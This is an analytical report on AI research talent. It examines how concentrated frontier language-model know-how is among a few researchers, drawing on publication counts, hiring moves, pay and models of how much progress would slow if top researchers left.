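Studies of published papers find a far bigger and more open field. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, examined 16,979 papers on language models that appeared online between January 2018 and early September 2023. Nearly two-thirds of the first authors in 2023 had never co-written a paper on language models before, and half had never co-written one in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that language models come from. Even among last authors, who are often a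 team's senior members, 39% were new to natural language processing.

But the newcomers were more likely to write about uses of ChatGPT, models that handle images, or applications in the natural sciences, while experienced authors were more likely to study how language models reason and how to evaluate them or make them smaller. Thousands of people can join the field in this way without adding much to the number who can train a frontier model.

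The companies that trained the largest models were also becoming less visible in published research. Movva and colleagues found that the combined share of language-model papers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3% before 2023 to 13.0% in 2023. Google's share fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. The companies may have been doing less basic research or keeping more of it secret. If secrecy was the main reason, publication records became a worse guide to frontier work just as that work became more important.

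That is a problem for the largest recent study of AI talent, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026). It uses authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to represent the world's best AI researchers. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and the study covers more than 10,000 of them. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports only 5,290 accepted papers, out of 21,575 submissions, probably because it counts fewer of the conference's tracks.

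According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, Ma and Yang found that China employed 40.6% of these researchers in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier. The United States employed 34.2%, down from 46.4%. Among authors with a first degree from a Chinese university, 69% now work in China, up from 57% in 2022.

If the 2025 sample was random, the margin of error on China's share is less than one percentage point. The 2022 edition used a much smaller sample, so the size of the change is less certain than the 2025 figures, but a change this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

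The implications for frontier models are much less clear. In the Carnegie ranking of institutions, Google was first in 2022 and Peking University is first now. KrASIA cites a separate count with Tsinghua University first and Google second, so the exact order is not very reliable. But if Google's researchers are publishing less, Google can fall in such a ranking without losing anyone. Some of the American decline may come from researchers who still work in California but have stopped writing papers.

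The number of authors is another reason for caution. NeurIPS has more than 25,000, whom Carnegie describes as the "Navy Seals" of AI. If there were 1,000 elite language-model researchers and all of them had papers at the conference, they would make up only 4% of its authors. If they all moved to another country, each country's share of authors would change by no more than four percentage points. Most NeurIPS authors also have no access to the computing power that frontier training needs, and many work on problems that have little to do with language models.

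The two groups also seem to differ in background. In the Carnegie study, 57% of NeurIPS authors had taken their first degree in China. According to an Economist analysis mentioned by 凤凰网, only 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from a Chinese university, so the conference would have been a poor guide to who built the model. Part of the gap exists because OpenAI is an American company, but American companies vary. A leaked list suggested that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence team came from China.

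The conference figures do show how many people might be able to join the elite. They fit Altman's guess about how many people could do this kind of research (tens of thousands or more) better than they fit any estimate of how many already do it.

### Why staff numbers don't settle it

The available staff numbers mostly count people who do AI research in general, so they are a poor guide to how many colleagues the top researchers have. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reports that China's AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024. Tencent had 992 AI researchers and Alibaba had 633.

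Jensen Huang thought 150 well-funded AI researchers could create an OpenAI. By that standard, Tencent's 992 researchers would be enough for six. Probably most of them work on other things, and the number of researchers is not what limits a lab. The 38 core contributors to Qwen3.5-Omni would be about 6% of Alibaba's researchers, but the two numbers are from different years, and Alibaba has other people working on other models.

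DeepSeek's publications show that it has a technical staff of around a hundred or more. The V3.2 list includes at least 94 researchers and engineers. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the company surveyed 85 developers and researchers who had used the model for programming in their daily work, and more than 50 engineers supplied tasks for testing it. That staff is small for a company whose models come close to the frontier, but much larger than a few star researchers.

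Cottier and colleagues counted the people at OpenAI who published AI research and found an average of only 31 a year in a dataset that ended in mid-2023. OpenAI's research received far more citations per author than Microsoft's or Google's. This fits the idea of a small and unusually productive group, but the count leaves out engineers who never published. Total headcounts overstate the number of researchers because they include sales, legal and support staff.

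None of these studies calculates a top share for everyone who works on language models, and public records probably couldn't support one. A lab could calculate one for its own staff. It would measure the value of every change that went into its models over a couple of years, for example by how much computing power the change saved for the same test score, and then establish who proposed, tested and built each one. Labs already have much of this information in their code histories and experiment logs, but they have little reason to publish it.

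Even then, some of the scoring would require judgement. Two changes may work well only in combination, so the value of each depends on whether the other is already in place. An engineer who stops a run from crashing prevents a loss but produces no visible improvement. One lab's records would also cover only that lab, so to calculate a share for the whole field, several competitors would have to combine their data and track people who change employers.

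## Why would so few people hold the know-how?

The cost of training explains fairly well why only a few people would know how to lead progress in frontier language models, though no public record shows how much of that progress the top researchers account for. A large run is so expensive that few people ever direct one. The people who direct one learn from failures that nobody publishes, so they are the natural choice to direct the next.

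### Few people get the chance to lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending and computing power in AI, puts the cost of pretraining GPT-4.5 at around $200 million in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to find that the most expensive training run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023.

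A company that can afford only a few such runs will want someone in charge who has led one before. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites a recruiter as saying that only about a dozen companies in China can still sustain heavy pretraining. If each makes three large runs a year, there are about 36 chances a year to lead one. On those numbers, the headhunter York's figure of 200 people in China who can lead large-scale pretraining is plausible if each run has several technical leads and many of them return for the next.

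ByteDance came to value this experience after starting without it. Zhu Wenjia, the first head of its model team, Seed, was an experienced engineer who had worked mainly on search, advertising and recommendations and had never trained a large language model. 36Kr reports that the company's founder then spent eight months recruiting Wu Yonghui, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind who had been closely involved in Gemini.

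Employers now look for experience even when hiring people early in their careers. ChinaTechNews reports that employers in China focus almost exclusively on people who joined a leading lab straight from a top university and have already delivered complete projects there. Two equally able graduates could therefore differ greatly in know-how after three years if only one of them started at a lab with thousands of chips. In this way, a few people can hold most of the know-how even if many others are just as able.

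Experience also goes out of date. A page of notes on *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said the company couldn't have trained that model with exactly the same software as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than any single cluster of chips could supply, so the team spread the run over several. People who had led the previous run had a head start, but these problems were new to them too.

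### What a training recipe contains

Researchers use the word "recipe" for all the choices that make a training run succeed. A recipe includes the model's size, the mix of data, the order of the training stages, and the settings that control how fast the model learns. It also includes many small tricks, such as ways to handle sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. 36Kr compares this know-how to chipmaking in the industry's early decades, when companies couldn't fully capture their manufacturing methods in patents and a few dozen engineers in effect owned the technology.

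Much of a recipe can be written down, as the K2-Horizon report shows. The rest is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by doing the work and find hard to put into words. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues, 2025) credits Polanyi with the term and with the observation that "we can know more than we can tell".

Part of the difficulty is that the choices in a training setup affect one another. Hugging Face warns that their effects often don't simply add up, and that no team has the time or chips to test every combination. A data mix that works for one model may be wrong for a larger one. Someone who has watched several recipes fail will have a feel for which changes are risky, but may struggle to turn that into rules.

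Results can also contradict common sense. Training on scientific papers doesn't improve a model's grasp of science much and can even make small models worse, probably because the papers' style is so narrow. A team that discovers this will use fewer papers. Its final report will list the mix it chose, but may leave out the mixes it rejected. Lewis Tunstall, who helped write Hugging Face's playbook, says in the abstract for a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

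Spending figures suggest how much outsiders miss. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going into the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. The final runs' share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), two much smaller Chinese companies. People who did the work funded by the other 77–90% know a great deal that nobody could work out from the finished model.

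Some know-how is easy to write down even though nobody fully understands why it works. *DeepSeek-V4* reports repeated jumps in prediction error during training, which going back to a saved copy of the model fixed only temporarily. DeepSeek solved the problem with two tricks. Only when trouble appeared, it updated the network that assigns tokens to different parts of the model out of step with the rest. It also kept certain internal values between −10 and 10. DeepSeek published both tricks but admitted that it had no full theory of why they worked. Any lab can copy them, but it has to find out by experiment whether they suit a different model.

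Each of these few people may hold only part of the know-how. 36Kr describes the loss of a key researcher as a loss of knowledge the team built up together, including its failed experiments and debugging experience. The leader of a training run may mostly know which colleague to ask. If so, hiring the leader alone would transfer only part of the know-how, which may be why founders like Mira Murati try to bring colleagues with them.

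### Why choosing the right experiments matters so much

Research taste is the part of tacit knowledge that employers seem to prize most. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes it as the judgement researchers use in open-ended decisions, and distinguishes choosing a problem from choosing how to attack it. In a frontier lab, it mostly means picking experiments worth running and interpreting their results correctly.

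Taste is valuable because labs can't run every experiment. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold back progress even if AI systems supplied plenty of extra labour. Suppose a lab can run 100 large experiments a year and 10 of them lead to improvements. Someone whose choices raise that to 20 helps the lab as much as doubling its computing power for experiments would.

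AI companies spend so much on computing that they might pay millions for an edge in judgement too small for outsiders to notice. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on computing outside its final training runs. If better judgement had made that spending 1% more productive, the company could have got the same results for about $45 million less. This figure overstates one person's value, since no individual chooses all of a lab's experiments and some of the money went on producing data.

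A lab can't necessarily match the benefit of a superstar researcher by hiring more very good ones. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes a lab with room for ten large experiments. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all get their insights from the same two experiments.

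The argument depends mostly on that last assumption. If the second very good researcher found a different pair of insights, the two researchers together would beat the superstar. In labs full of people with the same training and habits, insights probably do overlap a lot, but nobody has measured how much. Epoch AI also knows of no good way to measure researcher quality, so the example shows how a small edge could matter, but not that any particular star has one.

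Taste seems to grow with practice. Hugging Face calls model training a learning-by-doing discipline and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year. Researchers at well-funded labs have more chips, so they get more results, and seeing more experiments succeed and fail should also improve their next choices.

### What outsiders can and can't learn

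Labs have good commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and they have been publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index added new indicators and new companies that year, so those changes may explain part of the fall. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model at the time, and the whole industry is opaque about training data and computing power.

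Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Six months is long enough for a rival to finish a new model without using the idea in a delayed paper. By the time the paper appears, DeepMind's own researchers may have moved on to a successor to that idea.

University researchers face the more basic problem of being unable to practise at anything like the same scale. Hugging Face describes a typical outsider as someone who gets 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, perhaps through a research grant. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip, this would cost roughly $330,000 to $660,000, while GPT-4.5's pretraining cost at least 300 times as much.

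Anyone who wants to can still learn the basics. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), part of an August 2026 course at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, taught how to prepare data, split a model across many chips, save progress and restart automatically after a crash. Courses like this should increase the number of people who can keep a training run going, but they help less with deciding which of fifty promising changes to include in a $200 million run.

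### How know-how spreads when people move

The quickest way to get a rival's tacit knowledge is to hire someone who has it. Zhou Chang, who led pretraining at Alibaba for multimodal models (which work with images, sound or video as well as text), joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024 on a package of at least 10 million yuan a year. 36Kr credits Zhou with a rapid breakthrough in ByteDance's multimodal work, which became the basis of its successful video generator, Seedance. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot in 2026 and appears on the author list of its K3 model. Cheng worked mainly on post-training for software-writing agents, which was Zhipu's strength.

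Both stories fit the idea that people carry recipes with them. They can't show how much difference the two researchers made, because ByteDance and Moonshot had other capable staff and were already spending heavily on the same problems. Cheng's new job matched the old one, but this is better evidence that Moonshot wanted Cheng's know-how than that it would have lacked that know-how otherwise.

Researchers in China move between companies in several directions. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in a year. About 30 of them went to Tencent, including Feng Jiashi, who now heads a multimodal team there. A smaller group went to Alibaba to work on reinforcement learning and training infrastructure. ByteDance had hired Zhou from Alibaba, so know-how has moved both ways between the two companies. Moonshot and DeepSeek have kept most of their core staff.

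Researchers move between American labs in much the same way. Axios reported that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Murati's start-up Thinking Machines, left it in the summer of 2026 and returned to OpenAI. The Nobel laureate John Jumper had left Google for Anthropic at about the time Noam Shazeer moved to OpenAI. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% took what they knew to three direct competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI).

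Some labs hire far more of these people than they lose. In Nolan's figures, Anthropic hired 22 for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta in 2025. But 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The two counts cover different jobs and perhaps different months, so Meta may have been gaining engineers while it lost scientists.

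Anthropic's growth also helps test how long the know-how takes to acquire. Its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, which implies that roughly 60% of them arrived within the past twelve months. This is consistent with 宁明亮Seerning, which gives a median tenure of only 0.8 years for Anthropic's researchers. A company can evidently stay at the frontier while most of its technical staff are new. Perhaps the new staff brought enough know-how with them, which would suggest that it spreads easily. Or perhaps a small group of veterans makes the important decisions, as the insiders claim.

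Methods can spread even when no one changes jobs. 36Kr calls job interviews the most frequent channel for leaks, because candidates describe how their current team works. According to Axios, Apple has alleged in court that OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from prospective hires.

### Papers, open weights and distillation

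Published models let newcomers skip years of trial and error. Alibaba's Qwen team began with the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 on the design of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face recommends this approach because a proven design incorporates the results of thousands of earlier experiments. But the finished parameters in an open-weight release don't show what data the developers rejected or how many runs failed.

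Labs can also gain abilities through distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training their own model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Denain and Wu attribute over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

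Western labs also distill other labs' models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that strong open-weight models like Kimi make good teachers and are easier to modify than closed ones. Labs therefore have less need to take data from Claude or ChatGPT.

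Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that training on another model's outputs mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big jumps in ability come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster in a particular area, but finds that the operations Anthropic described had very mixed effects.

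If copying saved a lot of exploration, followers should spend a larger share of their computing budget on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax spent 23% on final runs, compared with OpenAI's 10%, which fits this prediction. But Z.ai spent only 12%, and MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its video models, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

Even successful distillation copies a model's behaviour but not its makers' judgement. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a lab with less computing power to keep up: develop better methods of its own, copy other labs' innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first gives it a chance of taking the lead. A company can therefore be just behind the frontier without any of the rare run leaders, but it still needs them to get ahead.

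Language models may make tacit knowledge explicit, however. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer the unspoken rules behind experts' decisions from the decisions themselves and explain those rules to novices. Frontier labs keep detailed logs of their experiments, so they could try this on their own best researchers. Colleagues at the same company would benefit before outsiders did.

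### What high pay can tell us

Employers clearly believe some researchers are worth a great deal. Reuters' sources said in the 2025 Gulf Times report that top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year. OpenAI offered $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in extra equity to keep a few who were considering joining Ilya Sutskever's start-up. Top engineers at big technology companies, by comparison, averaged about $542,000 in salary and equity. By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that superstar researchers earned over $30 million a year, while most of their colleagues at frontier labs earned around $1 million.

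The largest reported offers were Meta's signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025. Altman confirmed that Meta was making offers to OpenAI's staff. According to 宁明亮Seerning, Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such sums cheap compared with the value these companies create.

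Someone who earns thirty times as much as a colleague needn't be thirty times as good. Epoch AI explains the gap with economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", which occurs when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly worse people can't replace that person. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds but got nearly all the attention. A small improvement to ChatGPT reaches close to a billion users, so a researcher who is twice as good as average, or even a little better, might reasonably earn many times as much.

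Competition between employers can raise researchers' pay further without any change in their ability. In late 2025 a large Chinese technology company offered triple salaries to core engineers at leading model start-ups, ChinaTechNews reports, and the start-ups had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to keep them. The engineers' skills had presumably not changed. Recruiters now consider anything below 20 million yuan uncompetitive for a senior DeepSeek researcher, but top OpenAI researchers were earning far more than that in 2025. American companies have more money to bid with, and DeepSeek's researchers are unlikely to be that much worse, given what they have built with fewer resources.

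Companies also pay to keep people away from competitors. Suppose two labs want the same researcher, who would add $10 million to the profits of the lab that hired them and cost the other $30 million in lost business. Each lab should be willing to bid up to $40 million. 宁明亮Seerning argues that buyers set pay roughly this way, based on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person.

An employee of one big Chinese company told 36Kr that it had identified a competitor's ten most important people and was trying to hire all of them. If any of them refused, the company encouraged them to found a start-up instead and offered to help find investors. The company gets none of that founder's work, so its only gain is a weaker competitor.

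Some of the premium pays for information. Epoch AI notes that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments, and a rival that hires one may avoid repeating them. This part of their value should shrink as the information gets old. Perhaps that is why some of OpenAI's retention bonuses required people to stay only a year, though the company may just have wanted to get through a difficult period.

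Employers can also afford to overpay researchers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, a researcher's salary of $20 million a year is about 0.05% of what the company spends on computing power and infrastructure. A lab that overestimates a researcher's contribution fivefold will hardly notice the expense, so a high salary is poor evidence that the lab has judged that contribution correctly.

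## Would progress slow if the leading researchers left?

In 2026 Terence Coelho asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, how many technical AI researchers would have to quit to halve frontier progress over the next year. In his hypothetical, someone who knows every researcher's history picks the people whose loss would do the most damage, but the labs can hire replacements at once. The answer depends on how much progress the labs would make without those people, so a count of elite researchers can't answer the question.

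One reader used staff numbers to estimate how many researchers would have to leave to slow progress. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, Anthropic 2,500 and Google DeepMind 6,000, and the reader roughly doubled these figures to allow for growth, for a total of 25,000. The top 1% would be 250 people, and the reader guessed that losing the best 100 would halve progress. The reader's first range was 25 to 1,000 departures. After learning that about 50 top staff had already left OpenAI, the reader raised the lower end to 100, because slowing the whole frontier would take departures from several labs.

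The reader admitted having no relevant expertise and said the main uncertainty was how unequal the employees' contributions are. This is a serious gap because the staff figures give no basis for reducing 250 people to 100. The 25,000 figure also includes salespeople and lawyers and leaves out every Chinese lab.

Coelho suggested starting instead from 10,000 researchers, with 20% of them doing 80% of the work. If their output follows a Pareto distribution, the standard mathematical form of that rule, the top 67 people produce half of it. Losing those 67 would then halve progress if progress were proportional to output, but it probably isn't, which changes the answer a lot.

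### A simple model of losing the best people

If the labs' computing power stays fixed, a common assumption is that the rate of research is proportional to L^a, where L is the sum of everyone's contributions and a is between 0 and 1. Losing half of L would then halve the rate if a is 1, and reduce it by less if a is smaller.

There are good reasons to expect a to be below 1. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, so extra researchers help only if they can do something different. Labs are also short of chips. One AI researcher told Forethought that there was already a backlog of experiments. If so, the staff who remained after the leading researchers left could still keep every chip in use, though perhaps with worse experiments.

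In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, the person ranked r produces 1/r as much as the top person. If a is 0.4, losing the top 24 people reduces L to 49.6% of its old value and slows research by about 24%, since 0.496^0.4 is about 0.76. To halve the rate, L would have to fall to 0.5^(1/0.4), or 17.7%, which would require the top 266 people to leave. With Coelho's 10,000 researchers and the same exponent, halving the rate would require about 2,460 people to leave instead of 67.

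These numbers are only illustrative, and they change a great deal with the exponent:

| Exponent | Slowdown if the top 24 of 1,000 leave | Departures needed to halve the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 792 |
| 0.33 | 21% | 400 |
| 0.4 | 24% | 266 |
| 0.525 | 31% | 136 |
| 0.75 | 41% | 51 |
| 1 | 50% | 24 |

Nobody has a reliable exponent for frontier labs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4 for the returns to parallel research effort and gives labour a weight of 0.7 within that effort. Multiplying the two gives the 0.525 in the table. But the 0.7 comes from American data on all research and development, where about 70% of spending goes on labour. Frontier labs spend a far larger share on chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports an estimate based on AI labs that gives computing power a weight of about 0.67. If the two weights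 add up to one, labour gets 0.33, before any adjustment for duplicated work.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes another problem with historical estimates, which is that computing power and methods improved together, so it is hard to tell which caused what. A single exponent also may not hold for labs of every size. If the exponent *a* is 0.4, a lab of 1,000 researchers would achieve only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The same exponent implies that 1,000 researchers do as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which is easier to believe. The model is therefore more trustworthy for the loss of a few dozen people than for the loss of hundreds.

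In this model, replacing the top 24 with people as good as the average remaining researcher would shrink the slowdown by less than one percentage point. But the model assumes that people take all of their output with them when they leave. A deputy who takes over a leader's chips and authority might produce much of what the leader would have. If half of each departing researcher's output came from the job rather than the person, losing the top 24 would slow research by 11% instead of 24%.

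The model could also be too optimistic. Adding up contributions assumes that enough ordinary researchers can match a great one, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for a genius. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, treats research taste separately from coding labour for a similar reason. Taste affects how much a lab learns from each experiment, including those run by other people. If losing a few leaders made every experiment 30% less informative, progress would fall by roughly 30%, however small the exponent on labour.

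In an interview quoted in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), Sholto Douglas described why this judgement is hard to replace. He said that many researchers have long lists of ideas, and the difficult part is deciding which to pursue. Changes that help a small model can hurt a large one, and nobody knows in advance whether a promising trend will hold.

*Slow corporations* describes a hypothetical lab with 800 researchers of median quality instead of a normal lab's 4,000 of mixed quality. The small lab gets the same total computing but has only a week to use it. One commenter objected that such a lab would flounder mainly because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips, and that a lab that had always had few people would have automated far more of its testing. By the same reasoning, a sudden mass resignation would do more damage in the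 first year, the period Coelho asked about, than later.

Perhaps the labs could make up for lost researchers by buying more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to staff, the labs used much more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. A value above 1 means one input can replace the other fairly easily.

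But experiments near the frontier become more expensive as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, their estimate dropped to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useless without each other. In that case, a lab with more researchers than its experiments need would not slow down when the first few left. Once researchers became the scarcer input, each further departure would slow the lab proportionally.

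The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was one-third of training computing at every lab in every year. They also treated all staff as equally good, so their estimates don't show whether chips can replace a leading researcher.

### How much progress comes from computing power?

The labs' computing power is growing quickly, and that growth would presumably continue for a while after a mass resignation. Suppose this growth supplies 60% of frontier progress and better methods supply the other 40%. A 24% cut in the research rate would then slow overall progress by about 10%. Even if all 1,000 researchers left, progress would slow by only 40%. If methods instead supplied 60% and computing power 40%, 919 of the 1,000 would have to leave to halve the rate of progress.

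*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives computing power an even larger role. It models the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and finds that halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of task length. That result depends on an assumption that the paper calls contestable.

The best direct evidence comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They compared the training computing power of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several causes, to divide the differences in scores into four parts: computing power, improvement over time at all developers, lasting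 differences between developers, and factors specific to each model.

Computing power explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but 80–90% at the frontier. After adjustment for guessing, the best model's score rose from 30.2% in the first part of the period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). Training computing power rose almost 5,000-fold between the two models, enough on its own to account for the entire improvement.

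Better methods shared by all developers were worth another 7.5-fold increase in computing power, which is small compared with the 5,000-fold increase. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 would still have scored about 73% without those methods. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to chips.

A regression can only explain differences between models, so it can't show that the leading researchers hardly matter. Almost all of these models depend on the transformer, so it explains almost none of the differences between them. If eight people had invented everything the labs use, and the labs differed only in how many chips they had, the regression would attribute all the differences between models to computing power.

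Using 5,000 times as much computing power on a model also takes research, such as the work behind the new software OpenAI needed for GPT-4.5. If the people who could do that research had left, the company would still have owned the chips but might not have been able to use them all on one model.

The sample also leaves out most of the work on reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten such models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the computing power used while answering. When they included those models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest cause. Noam Brown and a fairly small number of colleagues get much of the credit for OpenAI's early work on reasoning, so the exclusion removes one of the advances that best fit the insiders' story.

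The figures for many large private models are also estimates by outsiders, since companies rarely publish the size of their models or training data. Mertens and colleagues got similar results when they left out the least certain figures, so their finding that scale explains most of the recent gains looks fairly solid, but it can't show how many people it took to make scaling work.

Another of their results leaves more room for individual judgement to matter. Among the ten main developers, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their computing power as those at the 10th, even after allowing for release date and lasting differences between companies. Some of this gap must come from models specialising in different things, but some may come from better and worse decisions by the people in charge.

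### A few big ideas and a lot of upkeep

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less computing power. An influential estimate put it at 22,000-fold for language models between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which innovations were responsible by removing well-known improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance.

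Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Together, the tested changes, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, saved a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7.

Two changes became much more valuable as models grew. One was the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. In the experiments, the transformer needed about one-eighth as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold reduction. The other change was DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, which corrected OpenAI's earlier advice on how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. It reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7.

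Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule supplied 88% of that gain. The two papers that introduced them had only 30 authors in total.

This is some of the strongest evidence that a few people originate the key ideas, but it is weaker evidence that those people were irreplaceable. The earlier advice did little harm while models were small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, suggests that researchers found the mistake soon after it began to matter, and that finding it required several very expensive training runs. If so, another well-funded lab would probably have found it before long. The transformer may have been much harder to replace, but most of its 352-fold advantage appeared only when companies built far bigger models,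 so the value of its inventors' work depended partly on what other people spent.

The field can also keep using inventions after their inventors leave. Noam Shazeer and Ashish Vaswani, who helped invent the transformer, both left Google, and Google could still build transformers. If today's leading researchers left, the field would lose the ideas they hadn't had yet, and we can't tell from the transformer's history how many of those another team would find.

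Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation. When the researchers varied the key estimate by 25% in either direction, the two big changes still supplied most of the explained gains. But the explained gains fall short of the 22,000-fold total by a factor of 6.5, and some of the missing gains may come from many small innovations by many people. The study also covers only pretraining efficiency, and only up to 2023.

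"Algorithmic progress" can mean much more than efficient pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides it into five kinds:

- Improvements to the core learning method. After the transformer and the correction to the scaling rule, these have probably saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018.
- Techniques that let models handle very long documents.
- Optimisations that suit a model to particular chips and software.
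- Better training data, including material written by paid experts and text generated by stronger models.
- Changes that give models new abilities, such as reinforcement learning and the use of images, which don't fit on a scale of efficiency.

The post's author has never trained a language model and asks for corrections, so its numbers call for some caution. They fit one example quite well. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, and nanochat, a recent open project, matches GPT-2's performance for $73, about 600 times less. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to optimisations and 8 to better data. If this breakdown is roughly right, the largest contribution came from data work, which labs can divide among many people.

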